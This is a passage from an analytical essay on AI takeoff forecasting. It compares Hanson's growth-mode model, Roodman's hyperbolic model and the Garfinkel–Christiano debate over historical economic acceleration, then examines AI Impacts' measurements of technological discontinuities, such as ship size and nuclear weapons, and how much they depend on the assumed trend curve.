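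Kremer's model also links size to growth, but in it every additional person speeds up invention a little. If growth modes have minimum scales, size makes no difference until the economy reaches a threshold. On a chart against output, the growth rate would rise smoothly under Kremer's law and in steps under Hanson's modes. Hanson thinks his chart of the data roughly shows these steps, although he describes it as noisy.

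### Extrapolating to the next mode

Hanson forecasts the next growth mode by assuming that it will resemble earlier ones in how much faster it is than the mode before it and in how much the economy grows before it arrives. Dividing the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three past speedups gives doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks for the next mode. Hanson also calculates that if the transition were as gradual as the industrial one and first became noticeable in 2041, then by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it had between two million BC and 2040.

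In *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), an article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson argues that only something that affects the whole economy could cause such a speedup. Farming, mining, energy and transport are each too small a part of a rich economy. But about two-thirds of income in a rich economy goes directly to wages, so machines that could replace human labour could have a large enough effect. People could build machine workers far faster than they can raise and train children, and computing gets cheaper much faster than the economy grows.

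Hanson also gives a reason why steady progress in machines might have a sudden effect. He pictures tasks as a landscape and machine ability as a rising sea. If many jobs need about the same level of ability, they form a plateau, and a small further rise lets machines do all of them at once. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects the opposite. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Such "weak links" hold back the rest of the work, so he expects growth to accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of them. In Hanson's formula, Jones's argument implies a small value of *a*, while a plateau implies a large one.

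Hanson's forecast of the next doubling time has moved around a good deal:

- In June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, it was between one month and four years.
- In May 2000 it was perhaps as short as two weeks, and the abstract of the later version puts it in days.
- In 2008 it was between a week and a month.
- In Hanson's *AI Risk Again* (2023) it is "every few months or faster", after a transition lasting roughly a decade.

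Part of the variation comes from the starting doubling time. The 2008 article says that the economy doubles every 15 years and that past growth modes were 60 to 250 times as fast as the ones before. Dividing 15 years by those numbers gives three weeks to three months. Getting a week to a month requires starting from the fitted doubling time of 6.3 years, a pace the world economy has never reached.

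The choice of formula matters even more. A sum of four exponentials fits the same data almost as well, and Hanson uses it to estimate a next doubling time of anywhere from 0.05 years (under three weeks) to four years. The close agreement among the estimates of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks therefore depends heavily on the CES form.

There are also very few transitions to learn from. The three speedups correspond to halving the doubling time 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2 times. If these are independent draws from a bell curve, the standard 95 percent prediction interval for the next speedup is 5.6 to 9.3 halvings, which would bring the doubling time down to between about seven weeks and three and a half days. But the first speedup starts from the growth of animal brains, and Hanson concedes that this is not obviously growth in world product. With only the two economic transitions, the interval for the doubling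 time runs from seven years, which would be no speedup, down to an hour and a half.

Hanson's forecast of the timing is even weaker. His dates for the next transition range from 1963 to 2162, depending on the formula and on what he counts, and some had already passed when he wrote. In the CES fit, output doubled 8.9 times under hunting and 7.6 times under farming. Anyone who expected farming to last as many doublings as hunting would have predicted the switch to industry about 1,200 years too late.

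Hanson tested the models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, very close to the actual 37-fold. The CES version, which he prefers, predicted 22-fold growth because it dated industry's takeover to 2060, but it got nearly the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years instead of 6.3. This is a fairly easy test, though, because much of the acceleration had happened by 1900. A harder test would be to predict industry from data that ended before industry began.

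Growth since 1975 counts against the CES fit. Its parameters imply that the doubling time of world output should have fallen to 14 years by 2000 and 12.5 by 2020. In the *Hyperbolic growth* series, the doubling that ended in 1975 took 15 years, the next took 20, and the one after that was taking longer still.

Evidence from prehistory is ambiguous. Hanson's *Testing My Growth Model* predicts that growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed 5,000 years ago. It cites archaeologists who found stone-pointed spears 200,000 years older than expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later villages. These finds suggest gradual change, but a 95,000-year transition doesn't fit Hanson's own paper, where a = 2.4 implies a sharp transition of about 2,400 years. If a were 0.094, as it is for industry, the farming transition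 would have taken about 61,000 years.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply to Hanson's 2023 post, raises the more basic question of how a forecaster can know when a table of past eras applies. Nobody would use such a table to predict the effects of a 100-megaton bomb, for example, but we know this only because we understand how bombs work. Hanson answered in the comments that his critic offered no other basis for estimating such rates. *A note on historical economic growth*, from the blog Cold Takes, finds no strong reason for growth modes to follow any pattern in their timing or speed, but accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess if they do. That seems about right. Two earlier speedups of more than a hundredfold are a good reason not to treat today's growth rate as a ceiling, but they are very weak evidence about whether the next doubling time would be weeks or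 years.

### Where Hanson belongs in the debate

Hanson's own language fits poorly with Martin's decision to list him among those who expect continuous progress. In his 2008 article, Hanson expects a "societal discontinuity" and writes that each past era "switched suddenly" to the next. By "suddenly" he means in much less time than the old economy took to double, so the switch to farming could take a few millennia and the switch to industry a few centuries.

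Martin's definition equates a switch of mode with a step, but the new sector in the example above takes over completely without producing one. Its ten-year rise would look like a step on a chart of the last 10,000 years and like a ramp on a chart with one point a month. Hanson's forecast is best described as discontinuous, because growth moves from one lasting rate to another that is at least a hundred times as fast. People living through the change would still see growth rise over several years.

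Martin probably grouped Hanson with Christiano because Hanson rejects Foom. In the comments on *Modelling Continuous Progress*, a reader suggested that the two camps disagree mainly about whether a single project would pull ahead. Martin replied that this disagreement follows from their disagreement about abruptness, because a single project pulls ahead only if growth is so steep that a lead of a few months is enough. Hanson's position doesn't fit this account, since he expects extremely steep growth but doesn't expect a single project to win.

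Martin's reasoning makes that combination less plausible. Suppose two projects grow equally fast, but one is three months ahead. The leader is about 1 percent larger than the other if both grow with an economy that doubles every 15 years, and 50 times larger if both double every 2.3 weeks.

Hanson therefore needs reasons unrelated to the growth rate, and *AI Risk Again* gives several. The leading project would have to keep its key innovation from everyone else throughout the explosion and manage its own enormous growth without internal conflict. Hanson accepts that farming and industry may each have come from a single innovation, but in both cases large parts of the world grew together. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* counters that a superintelligent system could build a highly productive economy of its own from scratch, whatever the human economy looked like. Data on total world output can't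 settle this dispute, because they would look the same whether one project or a thousand produced the growth.

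## Whether ten thousand years of output show one trend or several

The single-hyperbola and growth-mode accounts differ most on the millennia before the industrial revolution. Growth was already speeding up then if one hyperbolic law held throughout, but it stayed at roughly one slow rate if farming was a growth mode. Testing this requires figures for world output from periods when nobody measured it.

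### How researchers estimate ancient output

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) estimates world output by multiplying estimates of population and income per person. For 10,000 BC, it multiplies 4 million people by $400 a year each, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, to get $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. The same method gives $73.6 trillion for 2019.

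Maddison estimated average income for AD 1, 1000, 1500 and a series of later dates. For the years in between, Roodman assumes that income rose and fell with population. This is sometimes wrong. Historians think that incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400. Such errors have little effect on total output before 1500, which mostly reflects population, because estimated income only ranged from $400 to $625 while population grew about a hundredfold.

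The population figures up to 1400 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Published estimates for the same date rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but authors have copied and adjusted one another's numbers for decades, so their agreement is weak evidence that the numbers are right. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

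Figures for earlier prehistory are less reliable. Hanson's series includes an estimate of half a million people around 750,000 BC. Roodman checked the calculation behind it and found that multiplying the stated population density by the stated area gives nearly 10 million.

To gauge uncertainty, Roodman uses the error ranges from HYDE, a database of historical population and land use. They are plus or minus 1 percent for the year 2000, 5 percent for 1900, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC. Roodman gives the oldest observations about a third as much weight as the newest.

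### One law with random shocks

Roodman's model adds two terms to the hyperbolic law, in which the growth rate is a·y^b:

growth rate = a·y^b + δ + random shock

The constant δ allows for steady losses, such as worn-out tools and forgotten skills. The shocks represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions. A shock changes the size of the economy, which then changes how fast it grows, so a disaster in 3000 BC can delay all later growth. Given the economy's size at one date, the model gives a probability distribution for its size at the next. Roodman chose the constants that made the actual series most probable. For the period after 1950, he used about one observation per decade, because annual figures contain short-term recoveries that could distort the long-run estimate.

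The best estimate of b is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. A statistical test firmly rejects the hypothesis that the economy grew exponentially at one rate throughout.

When Roodman runs the fitted model forward from 10,000 BC, the simulated histories vary widely. In one of twenty, output becomes infinite before 3000 BC, and in some it is still finite in AD 5000. The median date for output to become infinite is 1527. When the simulations start from actual output in 2019, the median is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but the chance of never reaching it came out at about 1 in 10^69.

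The same exponent appears in a simpler projection. Roodman also draws a smooth hyperbola through the data, on which GWP reaches $500 trillion ten years before 2047 and $30.7 quadrillion one year before. On a hyperbola, output is proportional to the number of years left raised to the power −1/b. Cutting the years left from ten to one multiplies output by 61.4, so

10^(1/b) = 61.4, which gives 1/b = 1.79 and b = 0.56

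Each doubling therefore takes 2^(−0.56), or 0.68, times as long as the one before, compared with 0.5 times in Kremer's model.

The date 2047 is much less certain than its 16-year range suggests. With Roodman's constants, an economy of $73.6 trillion should grow by about 7 percent a year, but it grew by about 3 percent in 2019. When Roodman fits the model only to data up to 2000, the median date is 2031, so adding 19 years of data delayed it by 16 years. Using annual figures after 1950 moves it to 2073, but raising or lowering all the historical figures by roughly their stated errors only moves it between 2043 and 2050. The date therefore depends more on how one treats recent decades than on ancient history. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) also argues that statistical error makes it almost impossible to estimate a reliable date.

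The model also fits other data poorly. When Roodman fitted one version to estimates going back to a million BC, growth never took off in 98 percent of the histories it generated from that date. A single set of constants can't easily produce both a million years of near-stasis and a few thousand years of rapid growth. Roodman's preferred version avoids this problem by starting after the evolution of language. Income per person barely changed for millennia and then rose suddenly. When the model is fitted to that series, income becomes infinite before 6600 BC in half of the simulated histories.

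### The surprises of the nineteenth century and after

To test whether the industrial revolution broke the trend, Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated many paths to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was $741 billion, higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. He repeated this for 14 dates from 1600 to 2019, each time using only earlier data. If the model were right, the 14 results would be spread evenly between the 0th and 100th percentiles, and a high result would be no more likely after another high one than after a low one.

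Instead, 1820, 1870 and 1913 all came out above the 90th percentile. By chance, three such results in a row would turn up somewhere among 14 only about 1 percent of the time. The four results from 1990 on were all low. The growth rates implied by Roodman's series show why:

| Period | Average growth of GWP per year |
|---|---|
| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 0.04% |
| AD 1–1500 | 0.08% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.2% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% |
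| 1820–1870 | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% |
| 1973–2019 | 3.4% |

Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth "broke with the past", but he regards the break as only partial because the law still accounts for most of the long acceleration. When he fits the model to all the data and starts it in 10,000 BC, actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the earlier trend implied, though that trend already pointed to growth speeding up.

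The surprises could also be read as evidence against the hyperbolic law itself. Suppose growth rose once, over about two centuries, and then levelled off. Someone who kept fitting hyperbolas to the data would find output higher than predicted during the rise. Afterwards, output would be lower than predicted, because the hyperbola would predict still faster growth. Roodman's results follow this order, but a hyperbolic trend with one lucky century and a later slowdown would produce it too, and 14 observations are too few to tell these histories apart.

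### What Hanson's extra parameters explain

Hanson's best hyperbola went to infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 percent, against 1.7 and 1.8 percent for his two models with growth modes. These are probably errors in the logarithm of output, which he fitted, because they would be implausibly small as errors in output itself. For example, world population stayed level between AD 200 and 500, while a farming economy that doubles every 909 years would have grown by a quarter.

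Hanson's models should fit somewhat better than a simple hyperbola because each has eight adjustable parameters, while a hyperbola has two or three. But the usual statistical penalties for extra parameters are far too small to cancel a fivefold difference in error. The extra parameters let the curve bend sharply around 5000 BC and again in recent centuries, with a nearly constant growth rate in between. They also let growth settle at a steady rate at the end, which a hyperbola can't do.

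Still, the comparison puts the hyperbola at a disadvantage, because a smooth curve predicts output from the date alone. If a plague sets the economy back by 300 years, the curve will be wrong at every later date, even if growth depends on the economy's size exactly as the hyperbolic law requires. Hanson found that the main errors in his four-exponential model were fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years. Roodman's model allows for such delays by starting afresh from each observation, and it needs only four parameters. A fair comparison would test that model against growth modes with their own random shocks, which Hanson's error figures don't do.

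Roodman also objects that in Hanson's formula every mode has existed from the beginning and was at first too small to notice. Traced back to 10,000 BC at its doubling time of 6.3 years, the industry mode halves about 1,900 times. That leaves a fraction of the economy with more than 500 zeros after the decimal point, far less than a grain of wheat. Hanson's suggestion that a mode needs an economy of some minimum size would avoid this absurdity, but it isn't part of the formula he fitted, which describes when growth sped up but doesn't explain why.

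### Garfinkel's case for a one-off transition

Garfinkel tested Kremer's claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. He found very little support for it in the period before the industrial revolution.

Most of the argument is about which data can count as evidence. Suppose an economy didn't grow at all until 1700 and then grew by a steady 2 percent a year. Fitting the hyperbolic equation to its whole history would give a b greater than zero, because the economy was larger in the period when it grew faster. A good fit to data that include the last three centuries therefore can't show that growth was accelerating before 1700.

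Garfinkel took the standard population estimates from 10,000 BC, added later observations step by step, and estimated b each time. He could not distinguish b from zero, which would mean exponential growth, until about 1750. For data up to 1700, the range of plausible values ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave longer intervals more weight, b came out above zero, but mostly because of a single observation, the growth between 10,000 and 5000 BC. Without that observation, he again could not distinguish b from zero until around the industrial revolution.

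Garfinkel also looked at newer archaeological studies, which estimate past population from the number of human remains, charcoal deposits and similar finds dated to each period. Many of these studies show one large burst of growth in a region, often attributed to the start of intensive farming, followed by a flat or even declining population. Over the few thousand years around such a burst, population grew about as fast as it did between AD 1 and 1500 according to standard estimates. This pattern fits poorly with a steady acceleration. But some archaeologists doubt the method, and Garfinkel gives about a one in three chance that the data are useless for this question.

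Garfinkel finds it more plausible that the industrial revolution was a change in how economies grow. The revolution was very local, with Britain producing far more than its share of the key inventions while China, with about 30 times as many people, made little technical progress. This is hard to explain if population drives invention, as in Kremer's model. Countries of similar size can also grow at very different rates because of their institutions, as North and South Korea have, so something other than size might have held back every country before 1700. For example, pre-industrial economies got nearly all their energy from plants, which people ate, burned or fed to animals, and that limited how much energy each person could use.

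The historian Robert Allen has described how such a change could have happened. Trade made English wages unusually high, and coal was unusually cheap, so it paid to invent machines that saved labour. The machines and the research behind them then made growth self-sustaining. Garfinkel claims only that the evidence fits a transition at least as well as it fits a long hyperbola. He doesn't claim to have shown that this or any other transition took place.

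### Noise, parameters and the data after 1500

In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Christiano accepted the complaint about the early data. Growth appears faster from AD 1 to 1500 than in the ten millennia before, but this depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 1, and he thought an error by a factor of 1.5 could remove the speedup. Roodman's series confirms this. It has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 168 million in AD 1 and 438 million in 1500, and the table below changes only the AD 1 figure.

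| Population in AD 1 | Doubling time before AD 1 | Doubling time, AD 1–1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 168 million (standard) | 1,850 years | 1,080 years |
| 252 million (1.5 times as many) | 1,670 years | 1,880 years |
| 294 million (top of the HYDE range) | 1,610 years | 2,610 years |

Growth speeds up after AD 1 if we use the standard figure, but slows down if we use either of the other two, which are both within the stated margin of error.

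Christiano thought this should make people less sure of a long acceleration but should hardly move them towards growth modes. A model with three exponentials has more parameters, and each has to take a value that nobody could have predicted, so any specific version of it should start out less probable than a specific version of a simpler law. He also suspected that people take three exponentials seriously only because they already think of farming and industry as revolutions, and that belief rests on the same sort of guesswork that Garfinkel criticises.

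His other main argument was that growth accelerated most clearly in the period with the best data. World output grew faster and faster from 1700 to 1973, except during the world wars, and three plain exponentials fit the centuries after 1500 very badly. Christiano considers those five centuries about as informative as the previous eleven thousand years. This is reasonable if growth changes with the size of the economy, because in Roodman's series output doubled about seven times between 10,000 BC and 1500 and eight times from 1500 to 2019.

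Garfinkel replied that the later data fit both views, because a transition lasting a few hundred years would also look like acceleration. The period was also unusual because maize and potatoes from the Americas let farmers in Europe and China feed more people on poor land, which raised population for reasons largely unrelated to its earlier size. Even the modern figures are less reliable than they look. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by as much as 15 percent.

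Another commenter traced much of the disagreement to a prior assumption about whether growth tends to speed up once every so many doublings of output or once every so many years. Under the first assumption, recent centuries deserve most of the weight. Under the second, every century deserves the same weight, and the long flat stretch before 1500 counts heavily against steady acceleration. Christiano starts from the first assumption, and Garfinkel's regressions fit the second better. Economic history contains too few speedups to show which assumption is right.

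Garfinkel and Christiano also disagreed about causes. Garfinkel listed differences between farming and industrial economies, including energy, transport, education, law and organised research. Christiano answered that a long list of causes makes a sudden change less likely, since there is no obvious reason for them all to change at once. Garfinkel thought one change might have set off the next, as in Allen's account, but admitted that such explanations are never entirely satisfying.

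Roodman made two criticisms in the same discussion. He pointed out that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b equals 1, although any b above zero implies infinite output at a finite date. Garfinkel agreed that this was the more important question. Garfinkel's own estimate for the years before 1700 makes b = 1 very unlikely, but its range includes zero and extends almost to Roodman's 0.55.

Roodman's other criticism was that hardly anyone in this literature says what kind of errors a model allows. If every gap between curve and data can be explained as noise, any curve fits. A claim that growth was "roughly" hyperbolic can be tested only if its author says how large the gaps should be and whether one gap should predict the next. That is a good criticism of Garfinkel's essay and of Hanson's comparison. Roodman's own model specifies both, but it fails part of the test because its errors come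 in runs. However, the alternative he formally rejects is constant exponential growth over 12,000 years, which neither Hanson nor Garfinkel believes in. He also told Garfinkel that he was open to the idea that growth speeds up in episodes.

### A hyperbola with a break in it

The choice between one hyperbola and several exponentials leaves out a further possibility. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko finds that population growth was accelerating both before and after about 1700, but under different constants. His equation for the growth rate of a population N is

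growth rate = 1/T + N/C

Growth is nearly exponential while the population is small and the first term dominates, and becomes nearly hyperbolic as the population grows and the second term takes over. Yakovenko fits one curve to the years from 10,000 BC to 1700 and another to the years from 1700 to 2000, and they cross in 1693. From then on C is about a quarter of its earlier value, so the hyperbola is about four times as steep. At the crossing, the growth rate jumps from about 0.09 to 0.39 percent a year. If population had stayed on the earlier curve, there would be 0.8 billion people today instead of 8 billion, and the curve would not reach infinity until 3130.

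The published paper gives two values for the early time constant T, the time the population would take to grow 2.7-fold if only the first term mattered. The abstract gives 2,080 years, a number Yakovenko repeats in *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, and the main text gives 2,800 years. The main text must be right. According to the paper, the early curve reaches a certain level in 1191 and infinity in 3130, and under the equation those dates must be 0.693·T apart, so T is about 2,800 years. The paper's value of C also requires 2,800.

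Yakovenko attributes the switch to the industrial revolution and the large-scale use of fossil fuels, and he shows that carbon dioxide in the air rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. But Garfinkel notes that coal mattered little for growth until the nineteenth century. New crops and wider trade would fit a change around 1700 better. The exact year means little, because it is only the point where two fitted curves meet, and the population estimates before 1700 are unreliable.

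Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that the industrial revolution had no detectable effect on world output. He plots 1 divided by GWP, which turns a hyperbola with b = 1 into a falling straight line. Maddison's data seem to follow such a line closely from AD 1000 to 1955, with no bend. Nielsen acknowledges that there are no data between AD 1 and 1000 or between 1000 and 1500, and that the figure for AD 1 is 77 percent away from the curve. He also finds a clear break in Africa around 1820, when growth switched to a hyperbola about four times as steep.

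Nielsen's method makes large errors in fitting modern output hard to see, because 1 divided by output is tiny when output is large. His formula gives a GWP of about $1,980 billion in 1913, whereas Roodman's series, which also relies on Maddison, has $2,767 billion. The second figure is 40 percent higher, but on a chart of reciprocals starting in AD 1000 the gap is less than 2 percent of the chart's height. The formula implies growth of about 1.3 percent a year between 1870 and 1913, but the actual rate was 2.1 percent. The supposedly unbroken line therefore misses much of the growth that Roodman's test identified as surprising.

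Smooth growth in world output also wouldn't show that each country grew smoothly. Christiano suggested that past discontinuities may have come from a small group that grew much faster than everyone else. A sharp break in Britain could look like a gentle curve in world output, as with the fast-growing sector in the earlier example.

### What follows for the next acceleration

The figures rule out a constant growth rate for the world economy since farming began. They show several centuries of acceleration up to about 1970 and none since. They can't show whether growth was already accelerating before 1500, because the errors are larger than the effect. Roodman considered testing the law separately on regions that had little contact before 1500, but Eurasia makes up most of the world total, and the estimates for the Americas are too few and too uncertain. Better archaeological data may eventually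 help.

World output may well have gone through a step change in its growth rate, spread over two or three centuries around the industrial revolution. It is therefore a less certain example of "continuous, but fast" growth than Martin's use of it suggests.

*A note on historical economic growth* argues that the historical record undermines the assumption that growth must stay near its recent rate, whether it shows one trend or several, although the case for an explosion is somewhat weaker without a long hyperbolic trend. Garfinkel partly agrees. If growth has jumped twice before, he would put the chance of at least one more jump above 50 percent based on the historical pattern alone, though well below the near certainty in Roodman's model. Christiano's own reading of the historical record was "maybe, maybe not".

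The single-trend and several-modes accounts differ in how much warning they would give of a growth explosion. If growth depended only on the size of the economy, economists could calculate next year's rate from this year's output and see an explosion coming decades ahead. A new growth mode might not show up in world output until it was already a noticeable part of the economy. But growth has slowed since the 1970s, and the world economy now grows at less than half the rate that Roodman's hyperbolic law implies for its size, so the law is a poor source of warning. Even someone who accepts the law for the past needs a separate reason to expect growth to return to it.

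## How to measure a jump in technological progress

World output is a single series with poor early figures. Histories of individual technologies are shorter, but there are many of them, and some have good records. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) uses these histories to find out how often progress jumps, partly to set a baseline for what to expect from AI.

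### Turning a jump into years

AI Impacts chooses a metric, such as the height of the tallest structure, and fits a trend to past records. It then works out how long that trend would have taken to reach a new record, and subtracts the time that actually passed. In its example, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. A new development has now taken it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

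Measuring jumps in years of progress makes it possible to compare technologies as different as ships and explosives. AI Impacts records every discontinuity of more than ten years and calls those of at least a hundred years large. A technology that makes no progress for a century and then returns to its earlier trend all at once scores zero.

Deciding what the old rate of progress was takes the most judgement. In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers treat a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else. They keep the old trend after a single record far above it, and start a new, faster one only after two such records in a row. A researcher also judges whether each discontinuity is "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to be a real departure from it. If past records are few or scattered,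 a new one can easily fall a century off the fitted line without being remarkable.

### What the search found

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Only 20 of these were robust, and 14 were both robust and large. Ten events produced those 14, because one event can break several records. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, for example, set one record for carrying passengers and another for carrying weapons.

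| Event | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing with a weapon | 351 |
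| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing with a weapon | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Nuclear weapons produced the largest jump in the table. Over roughly a thousand years, the power of the best explosives had doubled twice, from about half that of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a further eleven doublings that would have taken some 5,500 years at the old pace. Using more exact data, AI Impacts estimates the jump at about 7,000 years of progress, or more than 3,000 with the other trends it tried.

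However, the result depends heavily on the metric. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* also compares costs, in 2014 dollars. TNT cost about $10,400 a ton, while the same energy from an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 including development costs. These estimates are rough, but they show no clear progress in explosive power per dollar, let alone a jump.

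The telegraph has a similar limitation. Before 1858, a message from New York to London went by ship and took over a week. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures the time to send 140 characters, a length it acknowledges is somewhat arbitrary. The first cable took about 16 hours to transmit 98 words. At that speed, a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, as Grace notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020).

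Two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither contains a ten-year jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the best program on a Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018. The ratings rose so regularly that a four-year jump in 2008 stands out, and part of that jump came from a switch to faster test computers. During this period, chess programs went from losing to the world champion to beating him without a large break in the trend.

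The other case is AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-labelling competition. The best error rate had fallen from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 25.8 percent in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 16.4 percent. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet was three years ahead of trend if progress is measured by percentage points of error removed, four years by halvings of the error rate, and six years by increases in the reciprocal of the error rate.

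AlexNet's failure to reach the ten-year threshold is weak evidence that AI progress is smooth. The earlier trend consisted of only two competitions, and ten years is a very demanding threshold for such a young field. On the first measure, even a program that made no errors would have fallen just short of it. AlexNet still represented several years of progress in one year, and a jump of that size could matter a great deal in a takeoff that lasts only a few years.

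### Why the counts are an upper bound

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. To find candidates, AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, offered a bounty for more, and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. It then picked promising cases for which it could find data. A sample chosen this way should contain more jumps than a random one, so AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound. The bound is loose partly because the researchers followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside that period.

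Measuring a single feature of a product also raises the number of discontinuities. Sixteen of the trends do this, for example by tracking the size of a ship, and they average 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. None of the six trends that measure how well a product does its main job had a large discontinuity. People can usually push one feature to an extreme if they are willing to sacrifice others. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, fired its shells about 25 miles high, but they were small and too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

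Grace expects many small errors in the data but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events. The trends against which AI Impacts measured the events are more uncertain.

### A ship 400 years early, or 11

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) tracks the Royal Navy's largest warships from 1637 to 1876. Their tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, has eleven discontinuities of ten to a hundred years relative to a trend that is linear until 1804 and exponential afterwards. Their weight has six. The largest discontinuity came in 1860, when HMS *Warrior*, one of the first two armoured warships with iron hulls, was 77 years ahead of trend in tonnage.

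All of these discontinuities shrink to less than ten years when measured against a hyperbolic trend. Plotted over time, 1 divided by the cube of tonnage falls roughly on a straight line that reaches zero in about 1869. This matches the hyperbolic equation with b = 3, in which each doubling of tonnage takes an eighth as long as the one before.

Some of this shrinkage is automatic. The hyperbola reaches infinite ship size in 1869, so a ship launched in 1860 can't be more than about nine years early, whatever its size. But this limit doesn't explain the shrinkage for earlier ships. HMS *Queen*, launched in 1839, was 41 years ahead of the exponential trend. A hyperbola fitted to previous ships reaches infinity in 1875, so the *Queen* could have been as much as 36 years early, but it was only eight years early. AI Impacts also found no dramatically new technology in the *Queen*, which makes it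 more plausible that the ship belonged to an accelerating trend.

The *Great Eastern*, a civilian steamship launched in 1858, is a more extreme case. It measured 22,990 tons, while the largest Royal Navy ship in 1855 measured 3,853 tons, up from 1,522 in 1637. AI Impacts has no long series for civilian ships, so it uses the naval trend instead. That seems reasonable, because the largest ship of any kind in 1855 was only slightly bigger than the largest warship.

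From 1637 to 1855, tonnage grew by an average of 0.43 percent a year. At that rate it would have taken 419 years to get from 3,853 tons to 22,990. Only three years had passed, so the *Great Eastern* was 416 years early.

On the hyperbolic trend, 1 divided by the cube of tonnage falls at a constant rate. Scaled to equal 100 in 1637, this value had fallen to 6.2 by 1855, or by 0.43 a year. Three years later, the *Great Eastern* lowered it to 0.03, which is a little over 14 years of progress at that rate, so the ship was about 11 years ahead of the trend. By weight, it was 407 years ahead of the exponential trend and 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one.

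The same calculation with two more curves gives the following results.

| Trend fitted to 1637–1855 | Tonnage predicted for 1858 | *Great Eastern*'s lead |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3,885 | 1,787 years |
| Exponential | 3,903 | 416 years |
| Hyperbolic, b = 1 | 3,936 | 115 years |
| Hyperbolic, b = 3 | 4,167 | 11 years |

The size of a discontinuity in years therefore depends on the assumed curve. All four curves give similar ship sizes for 1858, and the *Great Eastern* was between five and six times as large as any of them predicted. But they give very different dates for when a ship of that size should have appeared, so the same ship can count as a jump of 11 years or nearly 1,800, depending on the curve.

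The problem is worst near the end of a hyperbola, where even a ship a thousand times as large as the *Great Eastern* would have been only 11 years ahead of the trend. Roodman's hyperbola for world output reaches infinity in 2047, so no level of output in 2040 could be more than seven years ahead of it, even if the economy had grown a millionfold overnight. Someone who assumes such a trend will find hardly any large discontinuities near its end, however abrupt the changes are.

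Nuño Sempere, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, measures the *Great Eastern* differently, by how long it took for a longer ship to appear, which was 41 years, until the *Oceanic* in 1899. This measure doesn't need an assumed curve, but nobody can calculate it until the record is beaten. Sempere also finds that the choice of scale matters for records in travelling around the Earth. Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit was one year ahead of trend if progress is measured in hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead if it is measured by how many times the journey time halves. The trend in hours saved would eventually have predicted negative journey times.

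A curve that fits two centuries of records well can still predict the next twenty years poorly. Neither the exponential nor the b = 3 hyperbola matched the later ship sizes. In 1876 the largest warship in the series, HMS *Inflexible*, measured 8,946 tons. That was 33 years ahead of the exponential trend, but the hyperbola had predicted infinitely large ships several years earlier.

### When the pace changes instead

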